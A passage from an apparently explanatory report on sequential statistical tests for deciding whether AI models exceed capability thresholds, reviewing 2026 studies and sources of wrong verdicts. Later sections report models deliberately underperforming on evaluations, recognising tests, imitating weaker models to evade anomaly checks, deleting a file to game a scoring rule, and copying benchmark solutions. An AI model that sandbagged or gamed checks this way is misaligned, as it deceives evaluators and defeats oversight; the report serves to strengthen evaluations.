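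The test of the model's hypothesis uses the likelihood ratio of a rate somewhat below q against q. If q is 85% and the lower rate is 75%, each wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 1.67 and each right answer by 0.88, so six wrong answers in a row are enough to reach 20. The auditor can choose the next subgroup in any way, because under the model's hypothesis the ratio is not expected to grow in any subgroup. Zhou and colleagues also tried versions that estimate the lower rate from earlier answers, and versions that take a weighted average of ratios started at many possible points, so that decreases from before the auditor found the weak subgroup have less effect.

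The test of the auditor's hypothesis uses a rate above q and begins only at observation m, the audit's budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better. Suppose two auditors choose the same subgroups for the first m − 1 observations. After that, one keeps choosing subgroups that meet the standard, while the other has found a weak subgroup and keeps choosing it. Their results before observation m have the same distribution, so a test passes the system before then equally often for both. Such a pass is an error for the second auditor, so it can happen at most 5% of the time. The same limit therefore applies to the first auditor, even though the pass would be correct.

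However, the system can fail at any time. The two hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't find a weak subgroup if none exists. So each test can use the full 5% error allowance without a correction for running two tests.

A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the auditor would eventually have found any weak subgroup. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows. With a weak auditor, a flawed system can pass correctly under the test's rules.

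The same reasoning applies to a dangerous capability, except that the auditor looks for right answers instead of wrong ones. Finding a class of tasks on which the model succeeds too often shows that the capability exists, but a search that finds no such class does not rule it out.

### The audit experiments

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers to the 448 science questions in the benchmark GPQA instead of having a language model answer them. Simulated accuracy was at least 85% in biology and physics. In chemistry, it was 25% to 40% for a large weakness, 50% to 75% for a medium one, 60% to 77% for a small one and 92% to 96% for no weakness. They set q at 85%, m at 40 and the maximum at 250 observations, and ran each setting 100 times.

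The adaptive auditor was not told the subject of each question. It used small neural networks to predict accuracy from the question text, retrained them after every answer and chose questions with low predicted accuracy. It found the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. It worked best with the test that both estimated the failure rate and spread its stake over many starting points. An auditor with perfect knowledge of the weak subgroup could finish in as few as 15 to 25 observations, so the other audits used most of their observations to find that subgroup.

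The fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness. When there was no weakness, every method passed the system at a high rate, but the more adaptive auditors needed considerably more observations to collect convincing evidence that the model met the standard, because they were better at finding the hardest questions. Changing m to 10 or 70 gave similar results.

The second experiment used real data from a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system's output matched their labels in 88% of comparisons, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With q at 83%, the system would meet the standard on average but fail it in some categories.

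The same version of the test was again the most likely to detect the problem and needed the fewest notes, except when compared with an auditor who knew in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor learned from the text alone to concentrate on the weak categories. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

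## Where have such tests been tried on AI models, and with what results?

Most sequential tests of language models, including the adaptive medical exam and CELEUS, were designed to estimate a score. Four studies from 2026 used tests designed at least partly to reach a decision. Only one uses Wald's rule, and two compare a pair of models rather than one model with a set level. In three of the four, the researchers replayed answers that models had already given, so the reported savings are runs or labels that a tester could have skipped.

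### Wald's test on agent pass rates

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, to check whether an agent still works after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. The tester runs the agent many times on one scenario, such as sending a support ticket to the right department, and scores each run as a pass or a fail. The success rate therefore measures how reliably the agent handles that scenario, not how well it does on a population of tasks.

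In the worked example, the agent should pass 90% of its runs (p1), and a drop to 80% (p0) counts as a regression. The tester accepts a 10% chance (α) of passing an agent at 80% and a 5% chance (β) of failing one at 90%. Each pass adds 0.118 to the sum and each failure subtracts 0.693, so one failure cancels almost six passes. The boundaries are 2.25 for "exceeds" and −2.89 for "does not exceed". Twenty passes in a row from the start are enough to reach the first, and five failures in a row from the start are enough to reach the second.

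The numbers of runs given in the example do not follow from the formulas that come with it:

| Test | Runs stated in the example | Runs according to the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test, agent at 90% | 52 | 54 |
| Wald's test, agent at 80% | 34 | 54 |
| Fixed-length test | 109 | 190 |

The formula for the fixed-length test also includes a factor of two meant for comparing two measured pass rates, whereas here the tester compares one agent with two set levels. For this comparison, the normal approximation gives about 101 runs. Wald's test would then save a little under half of those runs on average, much as in the running example, rather than the 52% and 69% that Bhardwaj states.

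The experiments covered five language models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code). They took 7,605 runs and cost $227 in total. Of those runs, 5,250 checked that the software recorded and processed results correctly. The comparison of stopping rules used four of the models. A fixed-length test took 100 runs and Wald's test took 22, which is where the claimed 78% saving comes from.

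However, every agent in this comparison passed every run. When no run fails, Wald's test always stops after the same number of runs, which is why the reported length of 22 has a standard deviation of zero. The 78% figure therefore compares the fewest runs that can produce a pass with a round number chosen as the baseline. Under the worked example's settings, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would need more than 50 runs on average.

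The comparison also doesn't measure error rates, because there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. Bhardwaj lists the detection power of both pass/fail tests as zero for this reason, and writes that experiments with deliberately weakened agents are still in preparation. The totals are also hard to reconcile, since the 250 fixed-length checks would need 25,000 fresh runs, over three times the number reported. Either the checks shared runs or the total leaves some out. The runs were short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, and cost a third of a cent or less each. Results might differ on long agent tasks, where savings matter most.

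AgentAssay claims larger savings for two additions to Wald's test. One turns the record of each run into a short list of numbers, called a behavioral fingerprint, and tests whether these numbers have shifted. This test reported a change in 86% of checks after about 20 runs. Since nobody had introduced a known change, it isn't clear how many of these reports were correct. An agent can also change the length or structure of its answers without becoming less successful.

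The other addition uses only stored records, so it needs no new runs. It can't settle whether a new version has regressed, because testing for a regression generally requires runs of the new version, according to one of the paper's theorems.

A further shortcut, the "warm start", starts the sum at a value based on earlier results instead of at zero, which could defeat the purpose of the test. Suppose the previous version passed all of its last 20 runs. With the settings of the worked example, the sum for the new version starts at 20 × 0.118, or 2.36. This is already above the boundary of 2.25, so the new version passes without any runs. Bhardwaj notes that the shortcut preserves the error rates only if the two versions have similar pass rates, but that is what the tester is trying to find out.

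AgentAssay is one author's report on his own tool. It shows that Wald's rule is easy to build into agent-testing software, but its experiments don't test whether the verdicts are reliable.

### Precision targets and decisions on a vision-language leaderboard

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used recorded answers from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The answers came from a public leaderboard. The experiments covered six datasets with about 14,400 questions in total, and a model's score was the plain average of its six dataset scores. (The study exists both as a preprint and as a paper that Arviv and colleagues published in the Findings of ACL 2026. The two are the same work.)

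Each test began with 600 questions and added 100 at a time, using a Pocock design after each batch to determine whether the evidence was sufficient. The best-known result, an 80% reduction in cost, is for estimating a score to within 2.5 points. The table lists such precision targets separately from decisions.

| Goal | Share of the questions used |
|---|---|
| Score within ±3 points | about 15% |
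| Score within ±2.5 points | 20% |
| Score within ±2 points | about 30% |
| Score within ±1.5 points | about 50% |
| Rank five of the top 15 models | 60% |
| Decide whether a new model is at least 2 points better | 63% |
| Discard models below 60 points and score the rest within ±2 points | 30% |

The full benchmark measures a score to within about 1.35 points, so a target of 2.5 points nearly doubles the margin of error. If that margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the looser target alone cuts the test to about 29% of its length. Most of the 80% reduction therefore comes from accepting a less precise score, as in the medical study. A tester could shorten the test by nearly as much by choosing a smaller fixed sample in advance.

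For two of the decisions, the test skipped only 37% to 40% of the questions. Both involved models from the top 15, whose scores are close together. In the ranking experiment, the five models were within five points of each other, and some pairs could not be told apart even on the full benchmark. The decision about a new model could also end early when a 2-point improvement had become unlikely.

In a larger experiment, Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50. The sequential test usually needed at most 40% of the questions for pairs more than 2 points apart, but typically used the whole benchmark for pairs less than 1.2 points apart. It separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Much of this advantage is probably because the sequential test could use up to all 14,400 questions. They also did not correct for testing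 many pairs.

The case closest to a capability-threshold decision used a cutoff of 60 points. The cutoff ruled out 86 of the 206 models, and the test used 30% of the questions on average, compared with 50% when every model was scored to within 2 points. If the remaining 120 models each used about half the questions, they account for 29 of the 30 percentage points, and the discarded models must have stopped near the initial 600 questions.

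That is early to decide. According to Arviv and colleagues, samples of 1,000 questions or fewer often leave a margin of error of more than 5.5 points, so a model with a true score of 62 could easily score below 60 on such a sample. They don't report how many of the 86 models would have scored above 60 on the full benchmark, so the error rate of this decision is unknown.

The size of the saving is also uncertain. In the experiment on single scores, a margin of 2 points required about 30% of the questions rather than 50%, and the cutoff saved nothing compared with that 30%.

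### Deciding whether an update is an improvement

Developers update models often, and each time they need to know whether accuracy has changed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) covers cases where only a person can reliably judge whether an answer is correct. Its method, SOLD, classifies the change in accuracy as an improvement, a decline or negligible. A change is negligible if it is no larger than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

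The method works as follows:

1. Both versions answer every prompt in a fixed pool. If their final answers to a prompt are identical, that prompt needs no label.
2. For each remaining prompt, a language model acting as judge estimates the chance that only the new version is right, that only the old version is right, and that there is no difference.
3. SOLD draws a prompt at random, with unequal but known probabilities, and a person labels it. The label corrects the judge's estimate of the change in accuracy.
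4. Four e-processes measure the evidence on either side of the two tolerance limits. Labelling stops when they support one of the three verdicts.

An outcome counts as +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the true change, a wrong verdict requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses, so each gets half of the error allowance α. With α at 5%, each e-process therefore has to reach 40 instead of 20.

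The main result concerns which prompts to label. Neyman allocation, a common approach, makes the estimate as precise as possible and therefore rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version got a prompt right. Its prediction is then close to +1, but a person might still label the prompt −1, nearly 2 lower. Neyman allocation would label this prompt about a sixth as often as one on which the judge gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one right.

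As in Hsu and Shekhar's method, a rarely drawn prompt gets a large correction, so the tester has to bet cautiously on every prompt in case a surprising label turns up. The evidence then grows slowly even if the judge is always right. SOLD avoids this by making each prompt's chance of being labelled at least proportional to how far its label could fall below the prediction.

Zhou, Xie and Liu compared SOLD with other ways of choosing prompts, in simulations and on real answers. The table shows how many labels the others needed, relative to SOLD.

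| Method of choosing prompts | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, with the judge's predictions | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |
| Equal probabilities, without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |

In the hardest simulated case, accuracy rose by 7 points, the tolerance was 5 points, and all 3,000 prompts could be labelled. SOLD needed 1,535 labels when the judge was 84.1% accurate and 518 when it was 99.9% accurate. The number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 with a 93.3% accurate judge to 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one.

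The MMLU-Pro test replayed four updates of older open models, such as the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. A second dataset, EVOUNA, contains answers from five question-answering systems, marked by people. On EVOUNA, labelling at random without a judge took 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD. SOLD's advantage was much smaller in the four EVOUNA cases where the correct verdict was "improved", because the gains exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. In those cases, labelling every open prompt would have taken 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD.

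No method gave a wrong verdict in any of the 28,800 runs on real data. In simulations where the true change was exactly at the tolerance, SOLD gave one wrong verdict in 5,000 runs. The rate was far below 5% because most of those runs labelled every open prompt before reaching a verdict, and by then the answer was known.

SOLD reduces the number of human labels needed, but not the number of model runs, because both versions must first answer every question in the pool. This makes it useful for free-text answers that experts must mark, but not for tasks that a program can score. In the MMLU-Pro test, the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was far stronger than the models being tested. On questions that only one version got right, it favoured the correct version about 98% of the time. A developer testing its strongest model has no such judge. Zhou, Xie and Liu cite an earlier result that this kind of correction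 can at best halve the number of labels when the judge is no better than the model under test.

The test compares each version only with the previous one, so a series of "negligible" updates could together move a model past a fixed threshold unnoticed.

### Testing many groups of tasks at once

A release rule may apply to several kinds of task, and a model that exceeds the threshold on only one of them may already need safeguards. With ten kinds of task and α at 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires each e-process to reach 200 instead of 20. That wastes evidence if the model is moderately strong on all ten, because every e-process might stay below 200.

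Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, combine the evidence across groups, which they call strata. There are two obvious ways to do this. Averaging the e-processes works well if the model stands out in one group, and multiplying them works well if it stands out in all. The tester doesn't know which is the case, so the method combines the products of every possible subset of groups. With the default weights and m groups, this reduces to a short formula:

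combined evidence = (1 + cE₁) × (1 + cE₂) × … × (1 + cEₘ) − 1, where c = 2^(1/m) − 1

Here E₁ to Eₘ are the values for the separate groups. If all of them are 1, the formula also gives 1, so the combined measure starts where an e-process should. For ten groups, c is about 0.072. These are the results for two made-up cases, in which the verdict "exceeds in at least one group" requires a value of 20:

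| Evidence in the ten groups | Average | Product | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in one group, 0.1 in each of the others | 30 | practically 0 | 23 |
| 8 in every group | 8 | about 1 billion | 92 |

The formula reaches 20 in both cases, while the average and the product each reach it in only one. The formula assumes that results in different groups are independent.

The method uses closed testing to find out which groups are responsible. It identifies a group only after the combined evidence has reached 20 for every collection of groups that includes it. With ten groups, each one belongs to 512 collections. Identifying a specific group takes longer than showing that the model exceeds the threshold in at least one group, because evidence from the other groups can't show that the model is strong in this one.

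Dubey and Huo tried the method on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. They compared a larger and a smaller version of each of two old language models, GPT-Neo and GPT-2, on ten groups of 161 questions about different activities. The larger version was more accurate by 22.8 percentage points for GPT-Neo and 9.0 points for GPT-2.

The method needed 330 of the 1,610 questions for GPT-Neo and 730 for GPT-2 to conclude that the larger model was better in at least one group. It then identified an improvement in all ten groups for GPT-Neo and in nine for GPT-2. For GPT-2, the Bonferroni correction identified only four groups, and averaging identified eight.

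These results show that pooling can find more improvements with the same answers, but we can't use them to measure how often it would be wrong, because nobody knows in which groups the larger model is truly no better. The savings are hypothetical, since both models had already answered all the questions.

To test for a dangerous capability, a developer would replace the smaller model with a fixed success rate in each group. Finding that the model exceeds that rate in at least one group might then be enough to trigger safeguards. As with other e-processes, failing to find this would not show that the model is below the threshold in every group.

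Dubey and Huo also tested lower evidence boundaries in simulated medical trials. A single patient's response multiplied the evidence by three or five, so the evidence often jumped far past the boundary of 20, and the actual error rate was only a third to two fifths of the allowed rate. For trials with a fixed maximum length, they calculated boundaries 40% to 52% lower that still met the error limit. A capability test with few, highly informative items would overshoot in the same way and could also use a lower boundary, though the language-model comparison kept it at 20.

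### Wald's rule with item difficulty

None of these four studies weights answers by item difficulty, though educational tests based on Wald's rule have done so since the 1980s. The most similar methods in AI research use either IRT's item curves or a stopping rule for decisions, but not both. Ling and colleagues' table of representative adaptive methods lists three that estimate a model's ability with IRT and three that have a stopping rule, with no overlap.

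One of those three, R-AutoEval+, does use a threshold. According to Zhou, Xie and Liu, it tests whether a model's risk is below a set level. It uses a judge's predictions and labels prompts in random order. The table covers only some methods, and the adaptive medical exam did combine IRT with early stopping. But that exam ended once the ability estimate was precise enough, whatever the estimate was.

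The components of such a test already exist for language models. Li and colleagues calibrated five benchmarks on thousands of models, and this kind of calibration provides the item discriminations and difficulties needed for Eggen's weighted score. A researcher could replay a model's stored answers, from the most to the least informative item at a chosen threshold, stop at Wald's boundaries, and compare each decision with the model's result on the full benchmark. This would measure the error rates directly, which none of the single-model studies above has done.

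### From a capability threshold to a verdict

A sequential test needs a numerical threshold, but developers can define dangerous capabilities in other ways. Gekker and colleagues give three ways to set a threshold for finding software vulnerabilities: a test score, the number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or a level of skill such as "high-school level". Evaluators can convert the first two directly into success rates. For the third, someone first has to decide which tasks a person at that level could solve and how often.

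Gekker and colleagues also say that any capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond closely to the danger in question, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. A sequential test helps experts agree because the edges and error rates, chosen before testing begins, determine how the results lead to a verdict. Whether a 50% success rate on a set of tasks corresponds to a real danger remains a matter of judgement. In their example of a deployment decision, experts analyze the evaluation results before anyone decides, so a sequential test's verdict would be one piece of evidence among others.

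The small number of runs is another obstacle. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. One result was 6 completed runs out of 10, and another was 3 out of 10. The institute did not use a sequential test, but the running example shows that ten runs provide little basis for a decision.

With 6 successes and 4 failures, successes lead by two and the sum is 0.81, far below the boundary of 2.94. With 3 successes and 7 failures, failures lead by four and the sum is −1.62. Neither result is enough for a decision, which requires a lead of eight. The usual 95% intervals are also inconclusive, at about 31% to 83% for the first result and 11% to 60% for the second.

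If the true success rate behind the first result is 60%, the test would need another 29 runs on average, or another 60 if the rate is 50%. Ten runs are enough for the rule of eight only when at least nine of the results are the same. The test would reach a verdict within ten runs about 74% of the time for a model with a true success rate of 90%, but only about 5% of the time for a model with a rate of 60%.

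Now suppose the threshold is lower, at 10%, with edges at 5% and 15% and the same 5% error rates. Each completed run then adds 1.10 to the sum, and each failed run subtracts only 0.11. Six completed runs out of ten give the verdict "exceeds" in any order. Three completed runs are enough only if the third comes by the sixth run.

Even then, the verdict would apply only to that one simulated network, just as a verdict in AgentAssay applies only to one scenario.

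## What can make the verdict wrong even when the test is run correctly?

The rule of eight gives a wrong verdict 3.75% of the time for a model at 40% or 60%. That figure covers only errors caused by an unlucky draw of items. It assumes the items are independent, the scoring is correct and the model performs as well as it can.

A tester can make wrong verdicts from bad luck rarer by requiring a larger lead, which takes more items. This also works when related items make such verdicts more common, provided the extra items aren't all related to one another. Most other faults change the success rate itself, so a longer test only measures the wrong rate more precisely.

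### Related items

Benchmarks often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so five such answers are weaker evidence than answers to five unrelated questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish for the factor by which the variance of a score grows:

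1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1.8.

In Wald's test, this has roughly the same effect as dividing the boundary by 1.8. With equal boundaries of ±b and independent items, the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(b)), which is 5% at the nominal boundary of 2.94 and 3.75% at 3.24, where the rule of eight stops. Dividing both boundaries by 1.8 raises the error rates to about 16% and 14%. The approximation is rough because the average test covers only seven or eight groups.

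A required lead of fourteen brings the error rate back to about 4%, but raises the average test length from 37 items to about 64. If the bank has enough groups, taking one item from each and keeping a required lead of eight uses fewer items. Adding items from the same groups helps much less, because with a correlation of 0.2, even a very large group gives no more information than five independent items.

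In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect on real benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large once he allowed for the groups. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H and 3.05 on DROP, two reading tests. Squaring these ratios gives variance factors of 3.5, 1.2 and 9.3, so the 1.8 used above is within this range. If a tester gave all ten translations of an MGSM problem in a row, a model might get an "exceeds" verdict just because it could solve that one problem.

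A tester can't tell from a short test how strong the dependence is. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such standard errors are unreliable in small samples. The tester should therefore estimate the correlation beforehand, from earlier models' answers to the whole bank.

### Repeated runs of one task

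Results from repeated runs of the same task are especially closely related. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. With a correlation of 0.5 and five runs per task, Kish's formula gives a factor of 3, so 40 runs on eight tasks are worth about 13 runs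 on different tasks.

For a fixed budget, Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend more tasks with fewer runs each. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. The example assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.83, higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction is still 65%.

In the extreme case, a model always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Suppose it succeeds on 60% of the tasks in the population, and the tester draws ten tasks and runs them in rotation until the rule of eight gives a verdict. There is a 17% chance that the model can do fewer than five of the ten, which makes the verdict wrong, and a 20% chance that it can do exactly five, in which case the test never ends.

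### Faulty items

Suppose 30% of the items reject correct answers. A model that can really solve 80% of the tasks then scores 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. If the threshold is 60%, the model falls short, and a longer test makes the wrong verdict more likely. In the running example, where the threshold is 50%, the rule of eight gives these results:

| True success rate | Rate the test measures | "Exceeds" with sound items | "Exceeds" with 30% faulty items |
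|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 96.2% | 7% |
| 70% | 49% | 99.9% | 42% |
| 80% | 56% | over 99.99% | 87% |
| 90% | 63% | over 99.99% | 99% |

A share of 30% is realistic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Experienced engineers examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one faulty problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

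OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, automated agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

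Some of these faults can raise a model's score, because the tests are too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The best models score 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, no model could honestly score above 70%, so these models must be passing some of the broken tasks.

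Models can also pass tests from memory. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included memorized information from the software's release notes about a parameter the hidden tests required. Other models find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

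Some faults raise scores and others lower them, so a tester can't correct a score by dividing it by 0.7 and has to remove the faulty items instead. A fixed item order makes this easier, because most models will be tested on only the first hundred items or so, and experts can check those by hand. OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged SWE-bench Pro task. At that rate, a hundred items would need 500 reviews.

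*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) narrows the search for wrong answer keys by looking at which models get an item wrong. Stronger models normally do better on an item, but if its answer key is wrong, they tend to agree with the key less often than weaker models do. For each item, Land and Bikel fit one curve in which agreement with the key rises to 100% for the strongest models and another in which it falls to zero. They flag the item if the second curve fits better.

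One search for wrong labels used answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels. That figure comes from another language model, GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models, so the search and the check may share some errors. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key did almost as well, at 91.5%.

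Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Because there were so many unflagged items, the method still missed roughly two in five of all bad items. Like calibration, the method needs models that can solve the items.

### Several abilities behind one score

An IRT-based test usually assumes that one ability explains all the answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, checked this assumption for the subjects in MMLU, using records of over 6,500 models. For each subject, they calculated the correlation across models between answers to each pair of questions, then found the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The largest eigenvalue measures how much variation a single factor explains, and the second how much the next factor adds.

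| Subject | Largest eigenvalue divided by the second | Variation due to the first factor | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 12.69 | 64% | 1.87 |
| High school government and politics | 10.78 | 63% | 1.93 |
| College mathematics | 3.30 | 28% | 0.24 |
| High school mathematics | 1.87 | 21% | 0.16 |
| Abstract algebra | 1.70 | 26% | 0.17 |

The assumption of a single ability fits the psychology data well and the abstract algebra data badly. The low discrimination in algebra suggests that many models were mostly guessing, so the poor fit doesn't prove that algebra involves two abilities. Takayama and Shimizu call the results exploratory and use them to identify subjects that need a closer look.

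When a bank mixes abilities, choosing items by their information at the threshold can favour one ability over another. Suppose half of the items test recall of facts about known security flaws, and the other half require the model to find new flaws. Every item's difficulty is at the threshold, but the fact items have a discrimination of 2 and the others 1. The fact items then have four times as much information, so the test uses all of them before any of the others.

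A model that gets 70% of the fact items and 10% of the others right has a success rate of 40% over the bank. With δ = 0.3, the verdict is "exceeds" once the model has five more right answers than wrong ones on the fact items. This model gets that verdict 98.6% of the time, after about 12 items on average, none of which requires it to look for a new flaw.

Alternating the two kinds of item only partly solves the problem. Each fact item moves the sum by 0.60 and each item of the other kind moves it by 0.30, so for this model the average gain on one kind cancels the average loss on the other, and the verdict is nearly random. If the release rule is about finding new flaws, a separate test for that ability is safer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, a statistical method for checking whether a benchmark measures the one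 ability it is supposed to. The analysis requires developers to publish models' answers to individual items.

### Miscalibrated items

Random errors in item difficulties largely cancel out, but an error shared by every item does not. Suppose every item is 0.3 ability units easier than its calibrated value, perhaps because newer models saw similar questions in training. With a discrimination of 1 and δ = 0.3, a model at the lower edge of the indifference region then gets half of the items calibrated to the threshold right. The chance of wrongly concluding that it exceeds the threshold rises from 4.7% to 50%.

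A change in the testing method can also shift the scale. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded whether each answer was right, and the other recorded the probability that the model gave to the right option. The models tended to receive higher ability estimates on the first. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 60% and chooses it scores 1 on the first leaderboard and 0.6 on the second. A tester can detect such shifts by running a few models of known ability through the new set-up before testing the new model.

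Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination causes another problem, because some of those estimates are high only by chance in the calibration. If the true discrimination is 1 but the estimate is 1.5, the test stops at a lead of seven instead of ten, and the error rate at the edges rises from 4.7% to 10.9%. Checking the values on a second group of models corrects this. The models in both groups should be as varied as possible.

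### Grading errors

An automatic grader can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. If it makes each mistake 10% of the time, a model that scores 60% appears to score 58%, and one that scores 40% appears to score 42%. This raises the error rate of the rule of eight from 3.75% to 7%. A tester who knows how often the grader errs can use 42% and 58% as the edges and require a lead of ten instead of eight, which brings the error rate back to 3.8%.

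Lenient grading matters more when the threshold is near zero. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failures, and a model with no capability takes the 299-item test that rules out a success rate of 1%. The grader has a 95% chance of reporting at least one success. It reports about three false successes on average, few enough for a person to check them all.

To estimate a grader's error rates, people have to grade a random sample of the same answers. Agreement among several language-model judges is no substitute. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which describes a method for grading open-ended answers, warns that such judges share training data and conventions, so they can agree on the same wrong grade.

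Some models also exploit the scoring rule. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which a system earned points for producing text that matched a file. The system deleted the file, produced no text and got an almost perfect score. A tester can find such cases by reading the records of successful runs.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts, more time or suitable tools. Suppose a model would solve 60% of the tasks with good tools but solves only 45% with the tester's basic set-up. The rule of eight then gives a verdict of "does not exceed" 83% of the time. Requiring a lead of fifteen for greater certainty raises that figure to 95%.

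Details of the set-up can unintentionally lower a score. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run that took longer than 120 seconds as a failure, so their success rates depended on speed as well as skill. Gekker and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes cut off internet access for safety, although real attackers would have it.

A model may also underperform on purpose. Researchers and developers reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some wrote in their reasoning that a task looked like a test. In experiments, models have followed instructions to fail certain kinds of question while doing well on others. These findings make a low score harder to trust, though they don't show that any particular model has hidden a dangerous capability. A model that could solve 80% of the tasks but deliberately fails half of the ones it could solve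 will get the verdict "does not exceed" 96% of the time.

A verdict of "does not exceed" is less secure than one of "exceeds", because repeated failures show only that the model didn't succeed under the test conditions. A model rarely solves a hard, new task by accident, so repeated successes show that it has the capability, as long as it hasn't seen the answers or exploited the scoring.

The tester can reduce the risk of weak elicitation, which extra items don't fix, by trying several prompts and sets of tools on separate items and then running the test with the best combination. They can also fine-tune the model on a few solved examples and see whether its score rises sharply. If they expect better elicitation to add up to 15 points to the score later, they can lower the edges from 40% and 60% to 25% and 45% before the test starts.

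### Odd answer patterns in short tests

A model that deliberately fails some tasks may miss easy items while solving harder ones. A test that ends early gives evaluators little chance to notice this pattern, particularly if all its items are at the threshold difficulty and none are easy.

Suppose an honest model of a certain ability gets 95% of the easy items right, while one that is holding back gets 60%. The tester flags a model that misses too many easy items, with the cutoff set so that an honest model has less than a 5% chance of being flagged.

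| Easy items in the test | Misses needed for a flag | Honest models flagged | Models holding back flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 66% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 98% |

Signs of contamination also take many items to detect. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned the keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel's method flagged about 4.6% of the items it analyzed, so a 37-item test from such a bank would contain only one or two flagged items.

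One remedy is to set a minimum test length. Li and colleagues require at least 30 items, mainly to keep the estimates for very strong and very weak models stable. But extra items at the threshold add little, because even an honest model misses about half of them. A random sample from the whole bank would be better, because it includes easy items and covers other abilities and kinds of task. Twenty extra items would lengthen the average test for a model at 60% from 37 items to 57. The tester should decide beforehand how to respond to an odd pattern, such as with a longer test or a second attempt at elicitation, and leave the extra items out of the verdict.

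Checks for odd patterns in a model's answers work best against clumsy attempts to underperform. A model that imitates a weaker one, by solving the easy items and missing the hard ones, leaves no such pattern.

### When the tasks stand in for a danger

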